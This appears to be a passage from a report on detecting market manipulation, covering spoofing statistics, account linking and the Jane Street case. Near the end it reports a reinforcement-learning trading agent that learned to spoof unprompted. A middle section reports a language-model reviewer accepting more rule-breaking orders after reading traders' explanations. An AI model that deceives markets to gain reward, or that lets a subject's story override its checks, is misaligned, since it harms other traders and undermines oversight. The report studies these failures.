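The regimes in the table are calm and volatile periods that a statistical model inferred from the index. Chen and Hybinette hoped that comparing volatile days only with other volatile days would remove false alerts. Using a separate autoencoder for each regime cut the alerts from 41 to 26, but it also removed the alerts on three listed days, including the one with the highest Delta velocity in two years.

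Five of the models' nine misses fell on the two days of alleged marking the close, as one would expect from features designed to find a rise and a reversal. On one of those days, 10 July, the index hardly moved in the final hour, although the trading that SEBI documented made up more than 35% of all futures volume in the index's shares. A regulator who knows each trader's identity could see that concentration, but it can't be detected from prices alone.

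### What ten out of ten proves

A perfect result on ten days is weak evidence about recall in general. If the autoencoder's true recall were 74%, it would still catch ten independent cases in a row about one time in twenty. These ten were not independent, because they all came from one firm using two methods in one market. The researchers had also set the thresholds using earlier days from the same list.

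The list is also selective. SEBI chose the 30 most profitable days and examined only those minute by minute, so it would have left out a day with the same trading pattern but a smaller profit. Nobody has checked whether the omitted days were harder to detect, but they may not have been, since profit and Delta velocity were only weakly related on the 18 listed days.

### The American test

For the United States, Chen and Hybinette used the SEC's 2026 complaint in *SEC v. Patel*, about thinly traded shares. The option features don't exist for shares, so they scored each day for a price rise over ten minutes followed by a fall within five, with more weight where volume was high.

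The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen day of alleged manipulation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other day. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The shape score had an AUC of 0.91 for one share, ARQQ, and 0.81 for another, ACY. Scoring days by the speed of the price change alone did little better than chance, because minutes with extreme price changes are common in shares that few people trade.

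In ARQQ, the highest score on 8 October 2021 came at 14:33, within the period when the SEC alleges manipulation. In ACY, the highest score on the day the complaint describes in detail fell outside the alleged period. ACY had also had a speculative rally that spring, which produced similar rises and falls without any known manipulation.

A broader test on the same case used an autoencoder with 22 features. It flagged 30 of the 31 days of alleged manipulation, but also 28 of the 49 comparison days. Its precision was 52%, about twice that of the Indian result, but it was that high only because alleged manipulation made up 31 of the 80 days. If one day in a hundred were manipulated, a model with the same error rates would have a precision of about 1.7%.

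### Were the unconfirmed alerts false?

The Indian precision of 24.4% was calculated by treating every day missing from SEBI's list as free of manipulation. If ten of the 31 unconfirmed alerts had correctly flagged manipulation, precision would be 49%. Chen and Hybinette think incomplete labels may explain much of the apparent error, and offer some evidence.

They used a standard method to divide each alert's reconstruction error among the three features. On average, option price accounted for 40.5% of the error, implied volatility for 39% and Delta velocity for 20.5%. The proportions were nearly the same for confirmed and unconfirmed alerts, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions.

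The similarity between alerts can't show whether anyone manipulated the market on those days. Every alert occurs because the same three features produced a large error, so alerts are likely to resemble each other whatever caused them. With so few features, cosine similarity can also be high for days with different profiles. Two days whose errors split 40/40/20 and 50/30/20 across the features would score 0.97. It would help to compare these alerts with alerts on days known to be free of manipulation, but no list of such days exists. Chen and Hybinette acknowledge that the shared profile might be common to extreme days in general.

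They also compared the ten listed days with ten equally volatile days that had raised no alert, and Delta velocity still differed. This makes it less likely that the model was detecting volatility alone. But the comparison left out the 31 unconfirmed alerts, so it provides little evidence about them.

The two highest-scoring unconfirmed days were 4 and 5 June 2024, when India learned the results of its general election. Election results can cause volatile trading without any manipulation, but they can also make manipulation harder to spot. One of the episodes in SEBI's order took place on a morning when bad earnings news had already pushed the market down. To determine whether the June trading involved manipulation, investigators would need to know who traded on those two days and why.

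### Ten million sequences a day

A national system would face a much lower base rate than any of these tests. Precision depends on it as follows:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Take 10 million sequences of activity a day, each one trader's orders in one share, and suppose that 100 are manipulative. A model with 90% recall flags 90 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 legitimate sequences. Precision is 90 out of 10,090, or about 0.9%. The table shows what happens with lower false-positive rates and the same recall:

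| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.0009% | 90 | 50% |

For half the alerts to be right, the model can wrongly flag only about one legitimate sequence in 111,000. If each alert took 20 minutes to review, the 10,090 alerts in the top row would occupy about 420 people full-time.

The figure of 100 manipulative sequences is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. With 1,000 manipulative sequences and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision would be about 8%. Still, the calculation shows why good test results may not carry over to markets where manipulation is rarer. Manipulated orders made up 5% of Lin and Yang's test data. Their model's 40% precision implies a false-positive rate of about 7.5%. At that rate, precision would fall to about 1.3% if one order in a thousand were manipulated.

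It would also be hard to prove that a model had reached a false-positive rate of 0.0009%. A test on 100,000 legitimate sequences would produce about one false alert on average, too few to distinguish an adequate model from one with three times the false-positive rate. The regulator would need millions of sequences that it knew to be legitimate.

### What ranking and review can repair

Reviewers can prioritize among the 10,090 alerts. If they have time for 500 and pick them at random, they will see four or five of the 90 real cases on average. If a ranking puts half of the real cases in the top 500, they will see 45, and precision among the alerts they review will rise from 0.9% to 9%. The other 45 will go unexamined, so the surveillance system as a whole will have a recall of 45%, compared with 90% for the model alone.

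Even this requires an extremely good ranking. An AUC of 0.91 means that, on average, 9% of legitimate cases score higher than a manipulative one. Among 10 million sequences, that is about 900,000 legitimate ones. Some manipulative sequences would rank much higher than this average and others much lower, but an AUC that looks excellent over a few hundred days is far too low for a national market.

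Kularatnam and Stathaki propose ranking alerts by how closely they resemble examples that experts have labelled as spoofing. This would probably help with familiar schemes, but it would push a new kind of manipulation towards the bottom of the list.

Combining alerts over time is more promising, because manipulators tend to repeat themselves. But false alerts can repeat too. A dealer whose normal business involves cancelling many orders on one side of the book may trigger the same alert every day. A regulator that waited for three alerts would therefore be left with more false ones than if they were random. In that case very few would remain, because a legitimate trader with one sequence a day would get three in a 20-day month only about once in a million months. Waiting also lets the manipulation continue and misses anyone who manipulates only once.

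People who review alerts can remove false ones in ways the model can't, for example by finding news that explains the trading. But they never see the ten manipulative sequences that raised no alert, and they may wrongly close some of the 90 that did.

### Language models as reviewers

Exchanges and brokers have begun using language models for some of this work. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes software agents at its member firms that monitor alerts autonomously, with varying human oversight. Nasdaq added generative AI to its surveillance product in 2024. Analysts who tried it estimated that it cut investigation time by 33%, according to Markets Media's *Nasdaq Enhances Global Market Surveillance with GenAI* (2024), but the time saved is useful only if they still reach the right decisions.

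Kellaway and Withanawasam describe a prototype for insider-dealing alerts in *How London Stock Exchange Group is detecting market abuse*. When a price moves sharply, an analyst has to decide whether public news explains it. The prototype uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to judge whether a news item could have moved the price. It reached "100% precision" in identifying harmless news, but this figure is based on only six articles. A model that was right only 61% of the time would get six in a row right about one time in twenty. The prototype also labelled none of the price-sensitive articles harmless, a result that matters more and is based on a larger sample.

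Larger tests of the same kind of work in cybersecurity show that a filter can easily remove real cases. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that language models closed about 90% of false alerts, but also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. At the same rates, the 10,090 market alerts would shrink to about 1,000 false ones and 50 to 62 of the 90 real ones. Precision would rise from 0.9% to about 5%, but recall would fall from 90% to between 50% and 62%. Letting the model close an alert only when it was very confident recovered about a third of the lost attacks in the study.

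*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that, in a test on 1,247 security alerts, a structured investigation missed 3.1% of attacks, while the best earlier method missed 40.4%. Nearly all the attacks were two kinds of automated website scanning, which may well be easier to recognise than a trader's intentions.

Luo and colleagues tested four language models from 2026 on the same artificial market records as the logistic regression, without giving them any labelled examples. With neutral account names, the models' F1 scores ranged from 61% to 71%, compared with 70% for the fixed rules and 89% for the logistic regression. Their scores were 8 to 18 percentage points higher when the account names hinted at each trader's role, but a real manipulator's account would carry no such hint.

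Luo and colleagues also tested how a trader's explanation affects a reviewer. They showed the models 128 orders that broke the rules of a simulated market, which included simple limits on cash or holdings. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 orders when it saw only the order, the rules and the trader's account, and 19 when it also read the trader's reasons. Telling it to check each order explicitly against the rules reduced the number to 2. The other three models showed no clear effect, but a regulator could reasonably have its language models assess the trading before they read the trader's explanation.

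## Why small trades are hard to detect

A trade can be small in three ways. It can fall below a size threshold set by a rule. Its effect can be smaller than the price movements that happen anyway. Or it can earn a few dollars by itself but a great deal when someone repeats it thousands of times. Collecting every order, as the CAT does, solves the first problem. But complete records don't make a two-cent effect stand out in a price that moves by 20 cents, and they reveal repetition only if the system can link all the trades to the same person.

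### Large traders

The SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011) sets a typical size threshold. Anyone whose transactions in listed shares and options reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, must register with the SEC as a large trader. The rule is meant to identify the people and firms that trade the most and obtain records of their trading. Reaching the threshold does not suggest wrongdoing, and the law on manipulation also applies to traders who stay below it.

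The spoofer in the noon order book bought 900 shares for $9,000. She would have to do that more than 2,200 times in a day to qualify as a large trader. The 9,000 shares she offered and then cancelled would not count, because they were never traded.

In its April concept release, the SEC asked whether to raise the daily limit to 10 million shares or $100 million, which would spare many firms the paperwork. The CAT would still record all their orders, but the SEC would lose some information about who is connected to whom, since the registration form also lists a large trader's affiliates in the securities business.

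Brokers have to watch for customers who reach the limit without registering. One commenter told the SEC that this doesn't work, because a broker doesn't know what its customers do at other brokers. Someone who trades 1.2 million shares through each of two brokers is a large trader, but each broker has a record of only 1.2 million. The SEC has asked whether it could use the CAT's customer identifier to find such people itself.

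### How many trades it takes

The spoofer at noon saved $19 on 900 shares, or about two cents a share. Suppose a regulator compares the price of each of her purchases with the market price a minute earlier. An honest buyer will sometimes pay more and sometimes less, and the difference will average zero. If the difference is typically about 20 cents either way, a single purchase at two cents below the earlier price doesn't show manipulation.

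If s is the standard deviation of the difference for one purchase, the average over n purchases has a standard deviation of s/√n. Over 100 purchases, it falls from 20 cents to 2 cents, the same size as the spoofer's advantage. About one honest buyer in six would still do at least as well by luck, so 100 purchases aren't enough to tell a spoofer from an honest buyer.

The regulator therefore sets an alert threshold some way above zero, at za × s/√n. To limit the chance of flagging an honest buyer to 1 in 100,000, za has to be 4.26. The spoofer's own average varies around her true advantage, d. For it to exceed the threshold 90% of the time, d has to be higher than the threshold by 1.28 × s/√n, and this 1.28 is called zb. Putting the two together gives d = (za + zb) × s/√n, which rearranges to:

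n = ((za + zb) × s ÷ d)²

With d at two cents and s at 20, the regulator needs about 3,080 purchases. The table gives the result for larger and smaller effects:

| Effect ÷ noise (d/s) | Trades needed | Time at 20 trades a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2 days |
| 0.1 | 3,080 | 7 months |
| 0.01 | 308,000 | 61 years |

An effect one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many trades to detect. Most traders' records contain too few trades to detect the effect in the bottom row, which takes 308,000. The CAT's operator may delete data after three years, so a trader would have to make about 400 trades every trading day for the CAT ever to hold that many.

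Lowering the threshold so that the chance of a false alarm rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000, would only reduce the number of trades the regulator needs from 3,080 to about 1,900.

### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula treats trades as independent, but purchases a few seconds apart share the same price movement. If the differences for ten such purchases have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the ten contain about as much information as two independent ones, and the regulator needs roughly 17,000 purchases. The formula also assumes that the noise follows a normal curve. Real prices make extreme moves much more often than a normal curve implies, so honest traders, especially those with few trades, would cross the threshold more often than 1 time in 100,000.

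The regulator must also know what to measure. If it is unsure which pattern to look for, it can test a list of them, which requires surprisingly few extra trades if the right pattern is on the list. A regulator that tests 1,000 patterns can keep its overall false-alarm rate the same by allowing each test only a 1 in 100 million chance of a false alarm. This raises the number of trades it needs from 3,080 to about 4,750. If the right pattern isn't on the list, extra trades may not help at all.

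The most doubtful assumption is probably that honest traders have zero advantage on average. An honest, patient buyer who waits for dips might also pay an average of two cents less than the earlier price, and after 3,080 purchases the test would flag her 90% of the time. More data would make the regulator surer that her advantage is real, but it wouldn't show whether the advantage comes from patience or from false orders.

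### One trader with twenty accounts

Now suppose the spoofer's 3,080 purchases are spread evenly over 20 accounts, 154 in each, and the system tests each account separately. Her advantage is still two cents, but the noise in each account's average rises to 1.6 cents, which raises the threshold to about 6.9 cents. A given account has about a 1 in 800 chance of exceeding it, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 2.5%. If the system tested all the purchases together, it would have a 90% chance of flagging her.

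The records are the same in both cases. The system only lacks information about which accounts belong together, and it can't easily get this by testing possible groups. There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 accounts out of 1,000, so a test that wrongly flags one honest group in 100,000 would produce more than 10³⁶ false alarms. The links have to come from other evidence, such as a tax number, a shared address or money moving between the accounts.

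Linking the wrong accounts also makes detection harder. If the system correctly combined the 20 accounts but added an unrelated, honest trader who had also made 3,080 purchases, the average advantage would drop to one cent, and the chance of an alert would fall from 90% to 37%.

### Hiding among ordinary orders

Economists have a standard model of a trader who hides among other people's orders. In Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), one trader knows what a share is worth, while others buy and sell at random. A dealer sees only the total of all these orders and sets the price at her best estimate of the share's value given that total.

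Suppose that everyone else thinks the share is worth $10, give or take a dollar, and that the random orders typically add up to 10,000 shares of net buying or selling. The informed trader then does best by buying 10,000 shares for every dollar by which the true value exceeds $10. If she knows that the share is worth $11, she buys 10,000 shares, which on average raises the price to $10.50 and earns her about $5,000. The dealer can't tell that an informed trader took part, because random orders alone produce net buying of 10,000 shares or more about one time in six.

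The dealer moves the price by an amount that Kyle calls λ (lambda) for each share of net buying. If σv is the uncertainty about the share's value and σu is the typical size of the random orders:

λ = σv ÷ (2 × σu)

Here λ is 5 cents for every 1,000 shares. If the random orders typically came to only 500 shares, λ would be $1 for every 1,000. An order that would barely affect the price of a heavily traded share therefore moves the price of a thinly traded one a lot. Kyle also solved the model for many rounds of trading, in which the informed trader buys gradually and the price doesn't reflect everything she knows until the end.

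Data from the New York Stock Exchange are consistent with this. *Stealth Trading and Volatility* (Barclay and Warner, 1993) found that most trades were small, but that most of the cumulative change in share prices came with medium-sized trades of 500 to 9,999 shares. Barclay and Warner inferred that informed traders avoid large orders because these would give them away. *Stealth-Trading* (Chakravarty, 2001) used audit-trail data that identified types of trader, and traced the effect to medium-sized trades by institutions.

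Kyle's model and both of these studies concern informed trading, not manipulation. An informed trader moves the price towards the share's real value but would prefer not to move it at all, whereas someone running a pump and dump wants it to move. Under Kyle's rule, a trader with no private information makes no profit. If buying 1,000 shares raises the price by a dollar and selling 1,000 lowers it by a dollar, buying and then selling earns nothing. To profit, a manipulator needs selling to lower the price by less than buying raised it.

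### The case against Harsh Patel

In April the SEC (2026) brought a civil case against Harsh Patel, a day trader in Puerto Rico. It alleges that between May 2021 and January 2024 he manipulated more than 400 securities over a thousand times and made more than $5 million. According to the complaint, he typically placed many buy orders in quick succession to raise the price of a thinly traded share, then added more that he didn't intend to execute. These kept the price up while he sold, and he cancelled them afterwards.

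One of the complaint's two detailed examples is from 13 May 2021, when Patel allegedly bought 33,945 shares of AeroCentury in 11 minutes at no more than $8.50 each, for a total of less than $290,000. The lowest asking price rose from $7.49 to $8.70, or about 16%. He then sold all his shares within ten seconds at prices between $8.21 and $8.52, while his remaining buy orders showed demand for nearly 26,000 more. His profit was $19,456. The price he paid had risen by about a dollar as he bought, but selling the same number of shares lowered it by only about 30 cents. The SEC says the false orders helped attract buyers.

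Such a small amount of money could move the price because few other people were trading. The complaint explains that thinly traded securities have fewer interested buyers and sellers and a wider gap between bid and offer. In AeroCentury the gap was 14 cents before Patel started, compared with two cents in the noon order book. His trades made up about half of all trading in the share during those minutes, but his purchases and sales together came to only about 3% of the daily large-trader limit.

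The orders were not always tiny. The complaint describes the general method as hundreds of orders for fewer than 100 shares each, but the AeroCentury purchases averaged more than 1,400 shares. The list of affected securities also includes options on Tesla and Amazon. Those companies' shares trade very heavily, but an option with a particular strike price and expiry date may not.

The SEC's list of dates omits the AeroCentury trading of 13 May. Chen and Hybinette, who tested their models on that list, point out that it starts only on 25 May 2021, when Patel received a warning. Anyone who trains a model on the list would therefore label the 13 May trading as normal, although the complaint uses it as an example.

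Patel's brokers did notice him, though. On or about that date, one of them told him in a recorded call how his trading was moving prices, and by September it had decided to drop him as a customer. He moved about $3 million to accounts at two other brokers, which also warned him repeatedly. By August 2022 the brokers had restricted or closed the accounts in his own name and his company's. The SEC alleges that he kept trading in the name of a relative, who didn't know about the accounts, and later in the name of a friend. The friend's accounts triggered warnings almost immediately, but the trading didn't end until January 2024.

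In this case, detection worked much better than prevention. By November 2021, two brokers had independently warned the same man. A national system that collected brokers' warnings under one customer identifier could have linked these warnings. Tracking his trades in other people's accounts would have been harder.

### South Korea's switch from accounts to people

Until October 2025, South Korea's system monitored virtually all transactions, but account by account, because the Korea Exchange had no authority to use investors' personal information. The Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, said in its policy paper *Authorities Lay Out Plans to Stamp Out Unfair Trading Activities* (2025) that this left far too many targets to watch and made it hard to recognise one person's activity across several accounts.

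The Financial Services Commission's *Government Approves Capital Market Rule Changes to Strengthen Response against Unfair Trading* (2025) explains that a rule change now lets the exchange process pseudonymised resident registration numbers, in which a code replaces each investor's real number. On 28 October 2025, after test runs with 57 securities firms, the exchange began monitoring people instead of accounts. The Commission expects the change to show more quickly how much one person contributed to a price movement and whether someone traded with themselves.

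The authorities expected the switch from accounts to people to reduce the number of targets by about 39%. If every target used to be one account and is now one person, each person has about 1.6 accounts on average. The reduction should save work and remove some false alerts, since fewer targets means fewer chances to cross the threshold by luck, but it does not measure recall. The switch changes little for most investors, who have one or two accounts. For someone with 20 accounts in her own name, it would raise the chance of an alert in the earlier example from 2.5% to 90%.

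Linking each person's accounts would do less against groups, because each member has a separate registration number. The exchange reported 98 suspected cases of unfair trading in 2025, with an average of 16 suspects each, according to *부정거래·시세조종으로 건당 24억원 챙겨”…지난해 불공정거래 98건 적발*, a Korean newspaper report by 김. Most of the cases concerned inside information and only 16 cases involved price manipulation, so the average for manipulation may differ. The report also describes insiders who bought shares through accounts in other people's names.

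Such a code would have only partly linked Patel's ten accounts. Three were in his own name, two in his company's, three in his relative's and two in his friend's. A system that linked accounts by registered owner would have treated them as belonging to four customers. To link all ten to Patel, somebody would have had to notice other evidence, such as the roughly $847,000 that the SEC says he transferred from the relative's accounts to the friend's.

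### Do small trades do much harm?

A regulator might reasonably reply that this matters little. The spoofer at noon gained $19, too little for the sellers on the other side to miss. Investigators have limited time, and pursuing her would leave less of it for schemes that take millions. In a heavily traded share, an effect of a fraction of a cent may be too small to justify the false alerts that come with catching it.

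Small manipulative trades can add up when somebody repeats them. In June, Mingran Wang, a California fund manager, pleaded guilty over a scheme involving more than 3,000 instances of spoofing, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). He agreed to forfeit more than $1.3 million, or roughly $430 an instance. The SEC (2026) says he traded more than 150 thinly traded American depositary receipts, certificates that represent shares in foreign companies. In August the SEC (2026) settled with a Las Vegas man over an alleged four-year scheme that made about $1.1 million. An earlier settlement, which the SEC (2025) announced last December, involved about $374,000 over two years.

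These sums are modest for a national market, but the formula implies that a manipulator who gains less on each trade can make more in total before being detected. By the time the regulator had the 3,080 purchases it needed, the noon spoofer would have made about $58,500. If she gained only $1.90 each time, the regulator would need 308,000 purchases, and she would have made about $585,000. That would take about 60 years at 20 trades a day, so the problem mainly concerns firms whose algorithms trade thousands of times a day.

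The manipulator's profit also leaves out bystanders' losses. Patel's trades made up about half of the trading in AeroCentury during those 11 minutes, so other people traded roughly 68,000 shares among themselves at prices he had allegedly inflated. If those prices were 50 cents too high on average, the buyers overpaid by about $34,000, well above his profit.

It is sensible to prioritize large cases, but the size of a single trade is a poor guide to how large a case is. A better ranking would add up each person's estimated gains and the losses to others over several months, which requires linking accounts correctly. It would also have to include the person's existing holdings. In the earlier example, the fund that marked the close bought only a few thousand shares but raised the stated value of its holding by $200,000.

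## Trades that look legitimate: cross-market strategies and trading algorithms

Some disputed trading is large and visible. On the morning of 17 January 2024, the trading firm Jane Street was by far the largest net buyer of Indian bank shares and of futures on them, and the exchange recorded every order. The Indian regulator, SEBI, alleges that these purchases were part of a manipulation. The firm says they were arbitrage, which means buying something in one market while selling it for more in another. The autoencoder that Chen and Hybinette tested flagged that day, but an alert can't show which account is right.

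### A small loss and a larger gain

Suppose a trader can sell contracts whose value depends on a share's closing price. She buys 10,000 shares, which pushes the price from $100 to $102, and meanwhile sells contracts on 100,000 shares. Then she sells her shares, and the price is back at $100 by the close. The figures are invented:

| | Shares | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 10,000 | 100,000 |
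| Average price at which she bought | $101.00 | $100.00 (the close) |
| Average price at which she sold | $100.50 | $101.50 |
| Result | $5,000 loss | $150,000 gain |

The scheme requires a contract market much larger than the share market, so that 10,000 shares move the price but contracts on 100,000 don't.

A system that covered only shares would record a trader buying high and selling low, as honest traders often do, while one that covered only the contracts would record a successful bet. To detect the scheme, a system needs the orders from both markets and an identifier that links them to the same trader. It also needs the terms of the contracts and her existing positions, because she might have sold the contracts the week before.

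To compare positions that include options, the system must also adjust each option for its Delta, or sensitivity to the share price. With a Delta of 0.5, options on 200,000 shares gain or lose about as much as 100,000 shares.

The American CAT would record only part of such a scheme because it doesn't cover futures, which made up more than half of Jane Street's net purchases on 17 January. India's exchanges record all three markets, but the firm traded through four companies, each with its own taxpayer number. SEBI first linked them through the internet domain they had given when opening their accounts. Indian rules bar foreign investors from buying and selling the same shares within a day, so an Indian subsidiary made those trades. Over 27 months, the subsidiary took nearly all of the group's losses in shares, while a Singapore affiliate made 73% of the gains in index options. A system that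 scored each company separately could easily have missed the connection.

### What SEBI alleges

The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) contains the interim order SEBI issued on 3 July 2025. The order concerns BANKNIFTY, the index of Indian bank shares, on days when options on the index expired. On 17 January, trading in these options was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the underlying shares.

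The index had opened sharply lower after bad results from HDFC Bank. SEBI divides the rest of the day in two. The amounts are in rupees, and a billion rupees was worth about $12 million when SEBI issued the order:

| | Shares and futures | Index options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Net purchases of 43.7 billion | Bets on a fall equivalent to selling 321 billion |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Net sales of 53.7 billion | Closed some bets and let others expire |
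| Result for the day | Loss of 0.6 billion | Gain of 7.3 billion |

According to SEBI, the morning purchases held the index up, so people who priced options from the index paid Jane Street too much for calls (rights to buy) and charged it too little for puts (rights to sell). The afternoon sales then pushed the index down, which made the firm's options position more valuable.

SEBI describes the same pattern on 15 of the 18 days on its list. Over all 18 days, Jane Street gained 44.7 billion rupees on BANKNIFTY options and lost 2 billion on the underlying shares and futures. SEBI also cited the firm's trading on another index on three days in May 2025, after the exchange had told it in February to stop. SEBI put the total unlawful gains at 48.4 billion rupees, or $570 million according to Fortune (2025).

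To show that the purchases pushed prices up, SEBI compared the price of each trade with that of the trade before it and added up the differences. For ICICI Bank shares on the morning of 17 January, the total was plus 1,652.85 rupees for Jane Street's trades and minus 1,659.30 for everyone else's. These totals can't measure the firm's effect on the price, because they would imply that without Jane Street the share would have fallen from its opening price of 994.20 rupees to minus 665.

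The totals are so large because they count the same small movement over and over. If a seller accepts 987.70 rupees and a buyer then pays the asking price of 987.75, her purchase adds 0.05 to her total. After a thousand such rounds her total is 50 rupees, though the price has only moved back and forth between the same two values. The measure does show that Jane Street was willing to pay the asking price. Its purchases also made up 15% to 25% of trading in most of the bank shares that morning, which is better evidence of influence.

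### The firm's defence

Jane Street told SEBI in August 2024 that the trades served to "manage overall delta", or control its exposure to the index. After the order, it told its staff in a letter that it had engaged in "basic index arbitrage trading", according to ThePrint's *US trading firm Jane Street to contest India ban*. Tiwari and Modak (2025) report that the letter also accused SEBI of misunderstanding standard hedging, the practice of offsetting the risk of one position with another.

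The prices in SEBI's own order allow a partial check. Someone who sells a call and buys a put at the same strike price has in effect sold the index. The price she gets is the strike price, plus what she receives for the call, minus what she pays for the put. At a strike price of 47,000, the last prices in each minute give:

| Minute | Index calculated from shares | Index implied by options | Gap |
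|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:18 | 47,060 | 47,178 | 118 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

So the index was priced more than 500 points higher in the options market than in the stock market. *More than arb*, an article from the trade publication Risk.net, also reports this gap. An arbitrageur would have bought the shares and sold the index through options, and Jane Street did both. Over these minutes the shares rose towards the price the options already implied, while the options' price slipped. At least for the first few minutes of the day, that fits arbitrage better than SEBI's claim that a rising index misled options traders.

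However, arbitrage requires roughly equal amounts on both sides. In the first eight minutes, Jane Street bought 5.7 billion rupees of shares and futures in the six main banks and used options to bet the equivalent of 87.5 billion rupees on a fall in the index. More than nine-tenths of the options position was therefore not arbitrage against those purchases. A source told Risk.net that the firm was running parallel strategies, so the excess could have been a separate bet based on a forecast that the index would fall. Such a bet is legal unless the trader expects the index to fall because she is about to push it down.

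The afternoon sales are ambiguous too. An arbitrageur whose options expire that day has to sell her shares the same day, so reversing the morning's purchases is normal. But Jane Street sold about 10 billion rupees' worth more than it had bought in the morning, and unwinding the morning's arbitrage can't explain the excess.

In October 2026 the firm's lawyer argued that the bank shares had moved regardless of its trading, and had risen when it sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). This would help the firm if it was true on most of the days, but sales can hold a price down even while it rises. Professionals also disagree about the case. *Traders hedge on Jane Street manipulation claims*, also from Risk.net, found that market-makers tended to side with SEBI and bankers with Jane Street, while most people wanted more details.

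### No verdict yet

SEBI lifted its trading ban in July 2025 after Jane Street deposited the 48.4 billion rupees, but by October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. Nobody has ruled on whether it manipulated the market. The appeal before the Securities Appellate Tribunal is about which documents SEBI must hand over. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI's lawyer told the tribunal that the investigation was continuing and that the firm had never replied to the interim order. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that the tribunal has heard the arguments and reserved its decision on the documents.

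One dispute concerns who took the other side of the trades. SEBI redacted the counterparties' names, arguing that they are irrelevant because it doesn't allege collusion. But SEBI's theory is that Jane Street misled small investors. If the buyers of Jane Street's calls at 9:15 were mostly other professional firms, the theory would be weaker for those minutes.

Jane Street also relies on two reviews from late 2024, one by the exchange and one by SEBI's surveillance department. Both reportedly found no evidence that its trades had influenced the index to benefit its options. The reviews covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months in the later order, according to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*. If this account is right, three teams in the same country examined much of the same trading and reached opposite conclusions, and more data might not have resolved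 their disagreement.

SEBI brought another case of this type in September 2026, against two related companies that had allegedly used alternating futures trades to distort prices and profit from options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

### Proving intent

Sumit Agrawal, a former SEBI official, told DealStreetAsia that in court the regulator would have to prove "not just impact, but intent". In its order, SEBI infers intent from the trading itself, on the balance of probabilities. It argues that the firm repeated a distinctive pattern on 15 days, and that the purchases made no sense on their own because they lost money.

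The loss is weak evidence of manipulation, because a trader who hedges expects one side to lose when the other gains. Shares bought as a hedge against a rise, for example, will lose money if the market falls. The gains on options are also weak evidence, because SEBI started from the firm's most profitable days. The repetition is more persuasive, but an arbitrage program would also repeat its trades whenever the same price gap appeared.

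A better test would use every expiry day, including the unprofitable ones. The firm's account would be more credible if it bought shares only when they were cheaper than the options implied, and stopped when the gap closed. SEBI's account would be more credible if the firm kept buying after the gap closed, and bought more when its options position was larger.

Later prices can also help distinguish manipulation from legitimate trading. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a trader who pushes a share or currency price in the last seconds before a bet on it settles. Her trades contain no information about what the asset is worth, so the price should return to its earlier level after settlement, whereas an informed trader's effect should last. The model also predicts that market-makers will offer to trade more in those seconds, because uninformed orders are safer to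 trade against. A detector that looks for signs of a strained market could therefore miss the push. A reversal would not prove intent, however, because a large hedge can also move a price temporarily.

American prosecutors have obtained convictions by adding evidence from outside the order book. In *United States v. Coscia*, the first criminal trial for spoofing, they called the programmer who had written Michael Coscia's trading software. He testified that Coscia had wanted some orders to act "like a decoy". The program was built to cancel its large orders if they were about to be filled. The trading record fitted this design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2017.

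Messages can serve the same purpose. In 2020 a Chicago jury convicted two former Deutsche Bank traders, James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, of fraud after seeing the traders' chats and hearing testimony from a former colleague who had spoofed alongside them.

A surveillance system has the trading patterns but not the traders' chats or the algorithm's code, which investigators have to request from the firm. If the code still runs, investigators could rerun it on a past day's market data with the options position removed. If it still buys the same shares, the original purchases were not meant to benefit the options position.

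### A program that learned to spoof

Coscia told his programmer what he wanted, but a program that learns by trial and error may arrive at the same conduct without being asked. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually favours those that earned higher rewards.

David Byrd gave an early demonstration in *Learning Not to Spoof*. His simulated market had 1,000 traders who followed their own estimates of a share's value, plus ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. He first added a trader programmed to spoof. It made money at the expense of the ten fast traders, since only they reacted to the false orders. The other 1,000 traders did slightly better than before, probably because the fast traders could no longer exploit them.

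Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a learning program. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. It could buy at once, bid slightly below the market, sell, cancel or wait. The reward included no term for deception, but the program learned that spoofing earned the highest reward. It bought shares, placed bids that it later cancelled, and sold once the fast traders had raised the price.

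He also found a partial remedy. He trained a neural network to recognise spoofing in sequences of 20 actions, then used its score to reduce the program's reward or to make suspicious actions less likely. The program stopped spoofing and still made a profit, though a smaller one. A firm could do this with its own software, but the remedy only works on spoofing that the network can recognise. A program that earns more by spoofing may learn forms of it that the network misses.

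### Collusion without communication

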